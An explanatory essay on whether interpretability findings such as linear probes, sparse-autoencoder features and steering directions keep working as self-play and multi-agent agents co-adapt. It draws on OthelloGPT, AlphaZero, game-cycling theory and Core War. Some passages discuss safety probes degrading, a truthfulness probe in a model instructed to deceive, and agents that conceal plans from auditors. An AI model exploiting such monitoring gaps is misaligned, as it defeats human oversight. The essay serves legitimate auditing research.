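# Do interpretability findings survive co-adaptation in self-play and multi-agent training?

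## What interpretability findings are and what it means for one to survive

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output, and which of its internal quantities affect its behaviour. Most studies examine a single network after training has finished. This approach is poorly suited to self-play and multi-agent training, where several agents learn at once from each other's behaviour and keep changing after a researcher has examined them.

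A safety auditor might record the activations of an agent that plays a competitive game (the numbers its network computes internally while processing an input) and find a direction among them that signals a plan to attack. When the activations lie far along that direction, the agent attacks a few moves later. The agent then trains further against new opponents. Afterwards, the auditor can still compute a number from the same direction at the same layer, but has to decide whether it is still related to the plan.

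The first half of this story resembles a real study. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that had learned from rewards to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced a route across the board. Adding the classifiers' vectors to the activations made the agent abandon a short path for a longer one in up to 98.8% of attempts, compared with about 28% for random vectors of similar size. However, Sokoban has no opponent, and the researchers did not test the vectors after further training.

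Nobody appears to have held a finding fixed through a whole run of joint training while varying the opponents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and propose training probes on each agent as it learns, to see capabilities appear and disappear. For now, the answer has to come from experiments that each test part of the question.

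### Probes, features, circuits and steering directions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. To train one, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer, labels each input for the concept, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds an offset, and checks the sign of the result, so its output depends only on where the activations lie along a single direction. Shifts at right angles to that direction, however large, don't change the output.

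The best-known example of probing a game-playing network shows that a probe's accuracy can depend on how the board is labelled. OthelloGPT is a small language-model-style network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being told that a board exists. Its developers found that a linear probe could not recover the board well, but a more flexible, non-linear one could. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. A linear probe reached about 75% accuracy when squares were labelled black, white or empty, and 99.5% when they were labelled "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was.

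A probe's success shows only a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They added the probe's directions to the activations to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. OthelloGPT is still a limited precedent because it learned from randomly chosen legal moves, so it was not trained to win and never met an opponent that adapted to it.

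A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for something a person can name. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Single neurons usually make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models that break activations into many features, few of them active at once. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the active features' directions together to rebuild the original activations. SAEs are trained without labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

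A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. One example is the pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that lets a language model pick up a pattern from earlier in its input. A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change behaviour in a chosen way. One common method of finding it is to subtract the average activations on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. Another is to use the weights of a probe, as Bush and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for one input distribution, model or task may not work reliably on another.

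A probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a steering direction are each a set of numbers that stays fixed once computed. The numbers depend on the coordinates of one network's activations at one checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) and on the inputs the researcher used. Further training can change the coordinates, and new opponents can change the inputs the network receives.

### Training against opponents that also learn

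Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe its use in Go, chess, poker and video games in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. In population training, many agents train together, and each plays against or alongside others from the group. The two methods overlap in practice. For example, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) describes learners that draw each opponent either from their own past or from a population.

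In both arrangements the task is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time, so older data no longer describe the current situation. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020), which pits a simulated attacker against a simulated defender, attributes this to the other agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), which is part of the environment. For example, if the attacker discovers a trick and the defender learns to block it, the attacker's records of earlier games no longer describe how the defender plays. Self-play often stabilizes in practice, but the paper notes that this is not formally guaranteed. Where strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the agents may keep cycling through them.

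Co-adaptation occurs when two or more agents learn at the same time, each changing in response to the others. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on several interacting language-model agents, such as a challenger that proposes problems and a solver that answers them. *IB-RL* (2026) studies two dialogue models with separate weights and conflicting aims that train against each other. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a single model alternates between planting bugs in software and fixing them. Whether the agents share weights matters to an auditor because, when one network plays both roles, every update that improves bug-planting also changes the weights used for bug-fixing. Training in either role can therefore affect whether a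 finding about the other still holds.

### New inputs and new weights

Co-adaptation can change the agent's opponent, the agent's own weights, or both. If only the opponent changes, the agent is still the network the auditor studied, with every circuit intact, but it encounters situations that the auditor's data did not contain. If the weights change, the network may handle even the old situations differently.

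An interpretability finding can fail on new inputs even when the model's weights are fixed, because a concept's direction can depend on context. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a simple version of this for a probe that is trained to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then applied to blue ones. The probe works exactly to the extent that the square-versus-circle direction for blue shapes lines up with the one for red shapes. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe has no signal to use, and if they point in opposing directions, it gives wrong answers.

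OthelloGPT is an extreme case. Black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a probe fitted to tell black from white on odd moves alone would get the colours backwards on even moves in the same network. This is also why a linear black-and-white probe fitted to all moves together did so poorly.

A network can also use a different mechanism on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This suggests that the network has a simpler way to compute legal moves when few squares are empty. It still used the board representation late in the game, since editing that representation changed the predicted moves as intended. A researcher who had studied only openings would have had an incomplete account of the endgame, and an opponent that steers games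 into unfamiliar positions could expose a similar gap.

When the weights change, it is hard to match findings from the old network to the new one. Barez and colleagues point out that two checkpoints of one network may organise their activations along different axes, so a feature found in the first has no automatic counterpart in the second, and a probe or SAE carried between them degrades. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm stays the same. An agent that plays just as it did before may be using different internal mechanisms.

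Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested how the same probes held up when the model's weights changed and when the prompts changed. The probes detected harmful requests in four open language models. Tsatsos applied each probe, unaltered, to two successors of its model, a chat version and a version that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the weights shifted the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Switching to a second set of prompts on the original models lowered it from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84.

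Part of that second drop came from harder material, since a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts also lost accuracy. These successors had not trained against an opponent, so the small effect of their new weights can't be used to predict the effect of training against one that adapts. The comparison is still evidence that a finding can fail even when nobody retrains the network. Under co-adaptation, the weights and the inputs change together, so we can't tell from a drop in a probe's accuracy alone which change caused it.

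### Three levels of survival

A finding can "survive" in three senses. It is *decodable* after a change if a new probe, trained on newly collected and labelled activations, can detect the concept. It is *transferable* if the original probe or direction works without adjustment. It is *causally valid* if intervening on it has the same effect on behaviour as before.

Decodability is the easiest of these to show and the weakest. It establishes that the activations contain the information, and even that conclusion needs care, because a flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself from information the network never used. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the bare Sokoban board, and these probes did far worse. They also followed the agent through its first 50 million steps of training and found that the plan became easier to decode as the agent became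 better at using extra thinking time. Because they trained separate probes for each checkpoint, this result is about decodability and doesn't show whether a probe from one checkpoint would work at a later one.

Information can remain decodable from a model even when a tool fitted to an earlier checkpoint transfers very poorly. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted an SAE to activations from step 3,000 of the training of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with checkpoints saved throughout training. The SAE's explained variance was 0.91 out of 1 at that step. At step 143,000, the end of the same run, it was −0.86, which is worse than predicting the average activation every time. When McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, the old SAE's explained variance recovered to 0.73, which shows that much of what it had captured was still present in rotated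 coordinates.

Step 3,000 is only about 2% of the way through that run, while the successors that Tsatsos tested started from fully trained models. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two results. McCann found the same failure between copies of the model trained from different random starts. So in a population of agents, a dictionary built on one agent may be useless on another until someone fits the rotation between them.

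If a frozen probe for "plans to attack" stops detecting them, a safety auditor can't tell from this alone whether the agent has stopped planning attacks or now represents those plans differently. Refitting the probe can distinguish the two cases, but it requires fresh labels, which for a plan come from watching what the agent later does. A Sokoban agent reveals its route within a few dozen moves, while an agent that conceals a plan or waits for a rare opportunity provides far fewer labels.

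A probe that transfers may still lack causal validity, because it can rely on quantities that the network makes little use of. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the probe into SAE features and compared the features it weighted most heavily with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In a network that keeps learning, such a probe could keep scoring well even as the features that determine the answer change.

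A finding used only to detect a behaviour in a fixed network arguably doesn't need to be causally valid, because a feature can signal the behaviour without causing it. This argument is weaker for a network still in training, because nothing in the training ensures that a feature that doesn't help cause the behaviour will continue to accompany it.

A finding can also fail at the lowest level and still hold at a higher one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained probes on an image-recognition network that counts objects, and also swapped activations between images to see whether the network's count changed. In the last layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, but swapping those patches' activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly, but swapping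 activations changed the answer. An auditor who relied on probes alone would have dismissed the middle-layer activations that affected the count.

### A toy example of a direction that turns

The numbers in this example are invented, and real networks are messier. Suppose the concept "the agent plans to attack" shifts the activations by +2 along a unit vector when it is true and by −2 when it is false. The two cases are equally common, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs the activations in every direction. The best probe measures the position along that vector and predicts "attack" when the value is above zero. It is wrong only when the noise pushes a case more than 2 units in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

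Now suppose training rotates the concept's direction by about 53 degrees, so that the cosine of the angle between old and new is 0.6, while the size of the shift and the noise stay the same. A refitted probe measures along the new direction, where the shift is the full ±2, and is again right 97.7% of the time. The frozen probe still measures along the old direction, where the shift is only ±1.2 (0.6 × 2), so its accuracy falls to Φ(1.2), or 88.5%. For any angle θ, the frozen probe's accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ).

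| Angle between old and new direction | Cosine | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 35° | 0.82 | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| 53° | 0.60 | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 127° | −0.60 | 97.7% | 11.5% |

At a 90-degree turn, the frozen probe performs at chance, although the concept is as readable as ever. Beyond that, the probe is wrong more often than right. Moderate turns reduce accuracy only slightly. The 35-degree row matches the largest turn Tsatsos measured between a language model and its successor, and in the toy example a turn of that size lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points.

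Tsatsos derives the same cosine rule and compares it with real models. If turning were all that mattered, the old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that a probe fitted to the reasoning model achieved. They kept 88% to 98%. Unlike the toy noise, real activations do not scatter evenly in all directions, and part of the turn may have been in directions that the probe's weights ignore. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern. Measuring the angle alone is a poor substitute for running the old probe and counting its errors.

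A new opponent can make the frozen probe less accurate even if the direction does not turn. Suppose the opponent forces sharper positions, which push every case 1 unit further along the original direction whether or not the agent plans to attack. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the cut-off at zero is now in the wrong place, so the probe flags 15.9% of harmless cases, up from 2.3%. Tsatsos saw a version of this in practice, where a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% in the second.

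Steering also becomes less effective when the concept's direction turns. Suppose the later layers respond to the new direction, and the auditor tries to change a typical "no attack" case into a typical "attack" by adding 4 units along the old one. With a cosine of 0.6, only 2.4 of those units lie along the new direction, so the case moves from −2 to +0.4, barely past the boundary. The push also has a component of 3.2 units at right angles to the new direction, which may disturb something unrelated. If the concept's direction never turns but the later layers stop using it, the frozen probe will still be right 97.7% of the time, but adding the same 4 units will not change how the agent plays.

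## What theory and simulations predict when opponents keep changing

In the toy example, a concept's direction turned by an arbitrary angle, but game theory and simulations of agents that evolve against one another give some idea of how opponents actually change during training. In some games they become steadily stronger. In others they abandon a strategy and return to it later, so a finding that fails against current opponents might work again against later ones. This research covers which agents beat which and doesn't examine their activations, so it bears only indirectly on interpretability.

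### Why self-play can go in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that usually plays rock loses to one that has learned paper, which loses to one that has learned scissors, which loses to the rock player again. Each agent beats its predecessor, but after three improvements the learner is back where it started. A game with such cycles is called intransitive. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that self-play assumes the game is transitive, so that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

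Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, simulated two co-evolving populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing each move. In every generation, each player met all 20 members of the other population, and high scorers were more likely to leave slightly altered copies of themselves. Players could evolve to play almost exactly the best possible strategy, which is to choose each move a third of the time, but the populations didn't settle there. When one population played more paper, scissors scored better in the other, and both populations cycled through the three moves about once every 40 generations.

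Balduzzi and colleagues model this with what they call the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. The payoff to agent v against agent w is v′Aw, where A is a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. This equals v₂w₁ − v₁w₂, and v wins when it is positive. If both agents lie on the circle of radius 1, the payoff is the sine of the angle by which v is ahead of w. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn behind it and loses to everyone less than half a turn ahead.

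Place three agents on that circle, 120 degrees apart:

- R at (1, 0)
- P at (−0.5, 0.87)
- S at (−0.5, −0.87)

P's payoff against R is 0.87 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0, or 0.87. The same calculation gives S 0.87 against P, and R 0.87 against S. Each agent beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose self-play moves an agent 30 degrees around the circle at each step, so that every new version beats the previous one by 0.5. The third version beats the original by 1, the sixth draws with it, the ninth loses to it by 1, and the twelfth is identical to it. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would record twelve wins in a row.

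### What this would do to a steering direction

The disc game also gives a simple formula for how the value of a fixed change to an agent depends on its opponent. The formula is only an illustration, because an agent in this game is a pair of numbers and has no activations to steer.

Suppose an auditor looks for the small step that most improves an agent's payoff against an opponent w on the unit circle. A step of length e in direction u changes the payoff by e times u′Aw, so the best step points along Aw and gains e. If the opponent then turns by an angle t to w*, the same step changes the payoff by e times the dot product of Aw and Aw*. Because the matrix A rotates both w and w* by 90 degrees, the angle between them stays t, and the change is e cos t.

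At 60 degrees, half the benefit remains, and at 90 degrees none does. At 180 degrees, the benefit becomes a loss of the same size. At 360 degrees, the opponent is back where it began and the full benefit returns. The formula doesn't depend on the agent's own position, so these results hold even if the agent has moved in the meantime. Against the three agents above, a step that gains e against one loses e/2 against each of the other two, so the total is zero.

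If an auditor of such a game retested a steering direction only once, the result would depend on where the opponents were in their cycle. A direction that seemed to have no effect at 90 degrees could be fully effective later, and one that seemed unchanged at 360 degrees could have reversed earlier in the cycle.

The formula describes the effect on the *payoff*, which may differ from the effect on behaviour. A vector might make an agent more aggressive against every opponent, even though aggression wins games against some and loses them against others. An auditor who measured only win rates would wrongly conclude that the vector's function had changed. In the longer run, though, the payoff also affects behaviour, because training optimises for payoff. Once aggression stops winning games, further training will tend to weaken whatever in the network produces it.

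### Splitting a game into strength and cycles

Few games are as cyclic as the disc game. Balduzzi and colleagues study two-player games in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses average to zero over all possible opponents.

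The steering problem does not arise in a purely transitive game. The payoff is the agent's rating minus the opponent's, so the change that most improves an agent against one opponent also most improves it against every other.

When the outcome is a probability of winning, as in the Elo rating system for chess, the best direction still doesn't depend on the opponent, but the size of its effect does. Win probability in Elo is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, with a slope proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. A small improvement therefore adds about 25 times as much to the win rate in an even match as in one the agent already wins 99% of the time. An auditor might see a steering effect on win rate nearly vanish against weak opponents even though the direction hasn't changed.

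A slight extension of the disc game shows how the two parts combine. Each agent has a third number, its strength, and c times the difference in strength is added to the payoff. The best step against a given opponent now goes partly towards more strength and partly round the disc. When the opponent turns by an angle t, the step keeps (c² + cos t) / (c² + 1) of its original benefit.

| Turn of the opponent | No strength part (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 2 |
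|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90° | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 120° | −50% | 25% | 70% |
| 180° | −100% | 0% | 60% |
| 360° | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once c reaches 1, the old step never does harm, whatever the opponent does. An auditor's concern should therefore depend on how cyclic the game is among the agents that training produces.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed an answer for games that people play for enjoyment. They picture strategies stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how much cycling occurs there. The shape resembles a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. The worst strategies lose to nearly everything and the best beat nearly everything, which leaves little room for cycles at either end. In the middle, players of similar skill have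 different styles that counter one another.

They first prove that very long cycles of strategies exist. In Go, two players could use their early moves as a code, each placing stones on its own half of the board to transmit an identity number. Each then looks up in a prearranged table which of them should win and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle, and half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of code, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are contrived and fairly weak, and nobody would train an agent to use one. The proof therefore shows that the game contains long cycles, but it doesn't show that training runs into them.

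The empirical test covered nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 computer players by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random numbers it used. They included players that tried to lose, so that the sample covered the weak play at the bottom of the spinning top. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, the researchers used the results of matches among 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system.

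To measure width, they computed an equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average. They set aside the strategies in that mixture as one group, then repeated the procedure on the rest. A large group means that many different styles counter one another at that level. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. Two other games did not. One was the disc game, and the other was Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, where the groups kept growing as players got stronger.

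The StarCraft result is the only one of the nine that involves learned agents, and the hardest to interpret. AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat the earlier ones, which could not adapt in response, so the earliest agents look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the shape reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

They also simulated learning in a population that began with the weakest players. At each step, the weakest available player that could beat the population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled among strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population reached the strongest strategy in almost all the experiments. In the disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

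If trained networks follow the same pattern, findings should depend most on the opponent at middling levels of skill, so it would be risky to rely on a finding from a checkpoint in the middle of training. Cycles should matter less among strong agents. But the shape summarises how sampled strategies fare against one another, so a narrow top still leaves room for a rare opponent that beats a strong agent, such as one trained specifically to exploit it. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a very high level. The attacks on strong Go programs, discussed later, are another example.

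### Measurements in chess and Xiangqi

Chess was not among the nine games, but Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied it in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drawing on a collection of more than a billion human games from two online servers. They sorted players into narrow rating bands and calculated how each band scored against every other. In each year they examined, cycling peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players were. They suggest this is one reason people get stuck at that level, since players there have to learn answers to many different styles.

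Each "strategy" in this study is a whole rating band, averaged over thousands of people. Two players with the same rating and opposite styles count as one strategy, so the method could miss much of the cycling between individuals. It could also find false cycles, because the count of three-way cycles depends only on which band came out ahead. A tiny chance difference between neighbouring bands therefore counts as much as a heavy defeat. Where two bands had never met, the study used the scores that Elo ratings predict, which are transitive by construction. The overall shape is probably more reliable than any particular number of cycles.

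Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They also tested agents from a single self-play run, which is closer to the question here. The agents came from a Xiangqi version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against its latest self. Li and colleagues picked three checkpoints and played each pair at least 100 times. They report that the first beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with 0.54, and the third beat the first with 0.63. (Their text names a different winner for the last pairing, apparently by mistake, since only this reading produces the cycle they describe.)

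The middle result, a win rate of 0.54, is weak evidence. Over 100 games, chance alone moves a win rate by about five percentage points, so the two agents could be equally good. The other two results are harder to attribute to chance. The second checkpoint lost clearly to the first, and the third did no better than break even with the second, yet the third beat the first by a wide margin. At the least, strength did not rise steadily through that run.

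Li and colleagues then trained a new agent, JiangJun, against a population of past versions, choosing opponents according to an equilibrium of their results against one another. To see how exploitable it was, they trained a fresh opponent to beat it. That opponent won 8.41% of its games, compared with 25.53% for one trained against the ordinary AlphaZero-style agent. Population training made the agent harder to exploit but didn't remove the weaknesses.

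### Testing agents against their ancestors

Researchers who evolve competing robots and programs faced this measurement problem well before deep learning. The predators' success rate can stay flat for thousands of generations whether predators and prey are both improving or neither is. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed waiting until a run ends, then playing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation. The scores are plotted as a shaded grid. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient, because later individuals beat older opponents by more. If the populations cycle regularly, the grid should show diagonal bands, because an individual beats its recent opponents but loses to some older ones.

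Real grids are harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 from the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed very little change, and the other ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. In further rock-paper-scissors simulations, Cartlidge and Bullock showed that the patchwork can come from irregular cycles or from random drift, in which strategies wander without pressure from the opponents. The patchwork alone is therefore not enough to identify cycling, though some researchers had taken it as a sign of it. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend also looking directly at what the players do. They did this by logging when the best player of each population came to favour a given move.

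An auditor could fill the same kind of grid with a frozen probe's accuracy instead of wins, but the results would be ambiguous in the same way. If the probe fails, recovers and fails again, the agents might be cycling through strategies, or their activations might just be drifting.

*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) separates cycles that belong to the game's rules from those that arise in the search. A learner's score depends on which opponents it meets, so it can rise while the learner's overall quality falls. When this happens, training leads the learner back to strategies it had abandoned. Measuring how cyclic a game is therefore isn't enough to predict how much a particular training run will cycle. Two laboratories could train agents on the same game and get different patterns of cycling because they chose opponents differently.

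The usual remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents and continue training against them. Developers do this to very different degrees. According to Li and colleagues, AlphaZero trained only against its latest version, the original AlphaGo drew opponents at random from its history, and OpenAI Five mixed the two. Training against an archive penalises forgetting how to beat an old strategy. *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* identified a drawback in experiments that *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) summarises. As past opponents accumulate, more and more of the effort may go into beating them instead of current opponents.

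*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared four training methods on simulated predator and prey robots. It distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents, and opponents in general, estimating the last with opponents from separate runs. The best-performing method was the only one that didn't keep an archive. It trained candidates against ten opponents at a time, tested them against all 80 in the current population, and promoted only those that outperformed an existing member on the wider test. All four methods produced general progress in the long term, but at different rates and with different amounts of backsliding.

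The archive could plausibly help a frozen finding stay valid. If the old opponents stay in training, the situations in which the auditor made the finding keep occurring, and the network still gets rewarded for handling them. However, it might not keep handling them in the same way.

### Digital Red Queen

The most direct evidence on that point comes from evolving computer programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share one computer's memory. The goal is to crash the others and be the last one running. Because instructions and data occupy the same memory, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code, or its own.

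A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, the algorithm searched for a new warrior that did well against earlier champions. To avoid settling on one design too early, it kept the best warrior for each combination of the number of parallel processes started and the amount of memory touched. Old champions did not change, so this is self-play against past versions rather than full co-adaptation.

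As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved each warrior against a single fixed opponent, one of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these human designs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the evolved warriors were narrow specialists, and the average one beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human designs.

They then ran the many-round version 96 times, starting each run from a different human-written warrior and varying how many past champions each new warrior had to face. The warriors became more general over the rounds however many past champions they faced, and one of the best beat about 80% of the human designs. The longer history most clearly affected cycling, with 77% fewer three-way cycles when each new warrior faced the full history of opponents than when it faced only the previous champion.

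Kumar and colleagues also compared the 96 runs with one another. They described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors. Over the rounds, these scores became more alike across runs, even though every run had begun from a different program. The code stayed about equally varied across runs throughout, as measured by the spread of the numbers that a text-embedding model produced from each program's text.

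The convergence in behaviour was weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and some individual runs didn't show it. According to the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. "Behaviour" here means a profile of results, so two warriors can count as similar while fighting in quite different ways.

The measure of code also has limits, because a text embedding responds to how a program is written as well as to what it computes, so two warriors with the same logic could look far apart. Each run also began with a different ancestor and reused its own earlier champions, so some of the lasting variety may be inherited. Although the code as a whole had not converged, a linear probe on the embeddings could partly predict how general a warrior would be, accounting for a little under half of the variation on test data (R² = 0.46).

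The result suggests that agents that perform the same after the same kind of training may work differently internally. An interpretability researcher who worked out how one warrior functions could not assume that a warrior from another run with the same record of wins functions the same way.

But the language model could replace a whole warrior in one edit, while a neural network changes through many small adjustments to its weights and keeps most of its structure from one checkpoint to the next. Mechanisms should therefore be more stable within a single network's training than in this experiment. Networks with the same architecture and learning rule may also tend towards similar solutions, for reasons that don't apply to Core War. The experiment is evidence that behaviour can converge without the implementation doing so, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in networks.

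### Two rival predictions about mechanisms

One prediction is that the task forces agents towards shared representations. To respond to a threat, an agent has to compute something that differs between positions with and without the threat. Against a single opponent, it might be enough to detect a habit that the opponent always shows before attacking. Such shortcuts fail as opponents become more varied, but the actual state of the game remains useful. On this view, co-adaptation with a wide range of opponents should make interpretability findings *more* durable, and agents from separate runs should come to represent many of the same things. The concepts that researchers have read from AlphaZero's activations, covered in the next section, fit this prediction.

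The rival prediction is that mechanisms stay arbitrary because training selects only behaviour. Kumar and colleagues favour this explanation of their own result and compare it to evolution, where different species arrived at eyes or wings by separate genetic routes. If the same is true of networks, agents could keep changing how they compute a move long after settling on the move itself, and a circuit could disappear without any visible change in play.

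Payoff theory can't decide between them because it doesn't describe mechanisms. For example, Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game geometrically, and their description stays the same when a population of rock, paper and scissors players gains a redundant agent, such as a second scissors player that behaves exactly like the first. This holds however different the two players' weights are.

The disc game can be made to fit either prediction. Suppose a network stores its position in the disc in a hidden layer, and a later layer reads that position to choose a strategy. If the stored coordinates are rotated by any angle and the later layer undoes the rotation, every payoff stays the same, so no opponent could detect the change and no reward would favour one angle over another. But a frozen probe on the hidden layer would break. The prediction that a steering effect returns at 360 degrees has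 the same problem, because it assumes that the steering step still means what it used to. A network that has gone all the way round a cycle of strategies may play as it did at the start with different weights.

The two predictions can both be partly right. They seem to be for McCann's separately trained copies of one language model, which represented much the same content along different axes. If game-playing agents resemble these copies, the task determines many of the concepts they represent but not the axes, so a probe from earlier in training works only if it is refitted. Causal validity could hold or fail, since an agent may represent a threat accurately without using that representation to choose its move.

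An experiment could separate the predictions by training several populations from different random starts and comparing agents with matching results against a fixed set of opponents. If representations are generally shared, the same concepts should be decodable from all of these agents, and intervening on a concept should have a similar effect in each, after adjusting for differences in coordinates. If mechanisms are arbitrary, agents with matching results will often need different explanations.

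## Evidence from following self-play agents through training

Researchers have tested parts of these predictions by saving a self-play agent at intervals during training. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to see which facts about the game they could read from the activations. Studies published between 2018 and 2023 covered chess, Hex, Pong and two video games.

These researchers fitted new probes to each network they examined, so their results show what can be decoded from each network but don't show whether a probe fitted to one checkpoint would have worked on another.

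### Measuring chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most detailed of these studies, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), followed the chess version of AlphaZero through a million training steps. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. A search procedure uses these outputs to look several moves ahead. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search rated highly and the results of the games. Every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network took over the self-play games, so the agent and its opponent changed together throughout.

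McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any number that a program can compute from a chess position. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for qualities such as king safety and mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces attack). They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They then computed the concepts for positions from 100,000 archived human games.

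The main part of the network has 20 layers, with 16,384 activations in each. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on positions it had not seen. For concepts with a range of values, they chose the probe's weights to minimise

(mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. This makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. The probe's score, r², is 1 if it predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy in the same way, so that random guessing scores 0.

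They displayed the scores in what they call what-when-where plots. Each plot covers one concept (what), with training steps on one axis (when), the network's layers on another (where), and the probe's score as the height of the surface. A concept that the network learns late and computes gradually appears as a slope that rises towards later steps and deeper layers.

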